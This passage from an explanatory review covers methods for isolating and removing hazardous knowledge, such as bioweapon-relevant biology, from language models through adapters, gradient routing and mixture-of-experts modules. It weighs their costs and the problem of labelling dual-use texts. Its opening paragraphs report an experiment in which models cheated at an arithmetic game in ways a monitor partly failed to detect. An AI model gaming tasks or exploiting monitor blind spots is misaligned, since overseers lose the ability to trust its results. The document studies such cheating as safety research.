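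Ward and colleagues tested systematic errors by using a monitor that missed some kinds of cheating. In one environment, a model with 8 billion parameters could cheat at an arithmetic game in three ways, but the monitor detected only one. With the removable adapter on, the model used the detectable cheat in up to 38% of its attempts. Removing the adapter reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. However, the undetectable cheats had never become common in training, so this result is weak evidence about whether an adapter absorbs them.

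They did appear in some of the toy environments, which used a 135-million-parameter model, and removing the adapter suppressed them too. Training there also penalized detected cheating. Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails if what the adapter learns from detected cases doesn't extend to undetected ones.

The Wikipedia test is the best evidence on realistic errors in knowledge labels, because a working classifier made the errors. But the same classifier chose the biology articles for testing. If it regularly mistook some kind of biology for another subject, that material would have been missing from both the labelled training data and the biology test.

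### When no label is right

Some documents have no correct label. A paper on how a virus evades the immune system can help one person design a vaccine and another make a pathogen more dangerous. Labeling it as restricted keeps useful knowledge from vaccine researchers who lack access, while labeling it as general makes it available to everyone, including anyone who might misuse it. Developers could give the overlapping material its own module and switch it on separately, but they would still have to decide who should have it.

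SGTM lets developers leave such a paper unlabelled, in which case both parts of the model learn from it. This avoids an arbitrary label, but training then determines how much of the paper's content the model loses when developers remove the reserved part.

Absorption can make the overlap worse, because it can move harmless immunology into a virology module along with unlabelled virology, just as "Oregon" followed "California". The Wikipedia results are consistent with this. SGTM and the weak filter used the same biology labels, but the compute penalty on neighbouring subjects was 38% for SGTM and 7% for the weak filter.

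Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, measured similar damage in much larger models. They added eight new experts to each layer of an already trained MoE, trained those experts on biosecurity text and the original experts on general text, then deleted the new ones. They followed this with a light round of unlearning to remove remaining biosecurity knowledge. In a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 83.2% to 32.4% (guessing would score 25%). Its score on the MMLU exams fell from 82.4% to 77.2%.

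Most of the MMLU loss was in the related subjects of biology and health, which made up 15% of the questions but 57% to 75% of the decrease across three models. Scores fell by roughly 20 points in those subjects, compared with 1.2 to 2.8 points elsewhere. In one of the models, post-hoc unlearning alone removed about as much hazardous knowledge as Jin and colleagues' method and left nearly the same score on the related subjects (60.4%, compared with 59.8%). Since two quite different methods caused similar losses, the overlap between the subjects is a more likely cause than a flaw in either method.

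Cloud and colleagues argue that gradient routing could isolate a narrower set of abilities than filtering can, because a filter broad enough to stop a model from learning about bioweapons might make it useless at biology. They accept that some harm to related abilities may be unavoidable, and claim only that routing might lose less useful knowledge than filtering when both remove the same amount of unwanted knowledge.

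### Grouping text without labels

EMO avoids domain labels by making each document use one pool of experts, so that groups of experts form during training. Developers therefore don't have to label millions of documents or decide in advance which domains matter. But they can't know what a group contains until they examine it, so Wang and colleagues could name EMO's clusters only after training.

Naming a few dozen groups takes much less work than labelling every document, but a wrong name affects a whole group. The groups also form according to what helps the model predict text, so their boundaries may not match the ones a developer needs. EMO's "health, medical & wellness" cluster could plausibly include vaccines, pathogens and diet advice. A developer who wants to restrict only dangerous work on pathogens would still need labelled examples to find out whether any smaller group of experts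 corresponds to that work.

Finding experts to remove is also harder than finding experts to keep. Overlooking a useful expert when choosing a subset to keep reduces accuracy a little, but removing a domain requires finding every expert that can support it. EMO's training makes this difficult because its randomly sized pools contain about 67 of the 127 routed experts on average. Text on pathogens can therefore train experts well outside the medical cluster, and all of it also trains the shared expert and the attention layers.

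Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, switching off clusters associated with gambling or adult content in products for children, and making biomedical experts available only in some settings. They measure how well EMO performs with the experts an operator keeps, but don't compare a model that has lost its medical experts with one that never trained on medical text.
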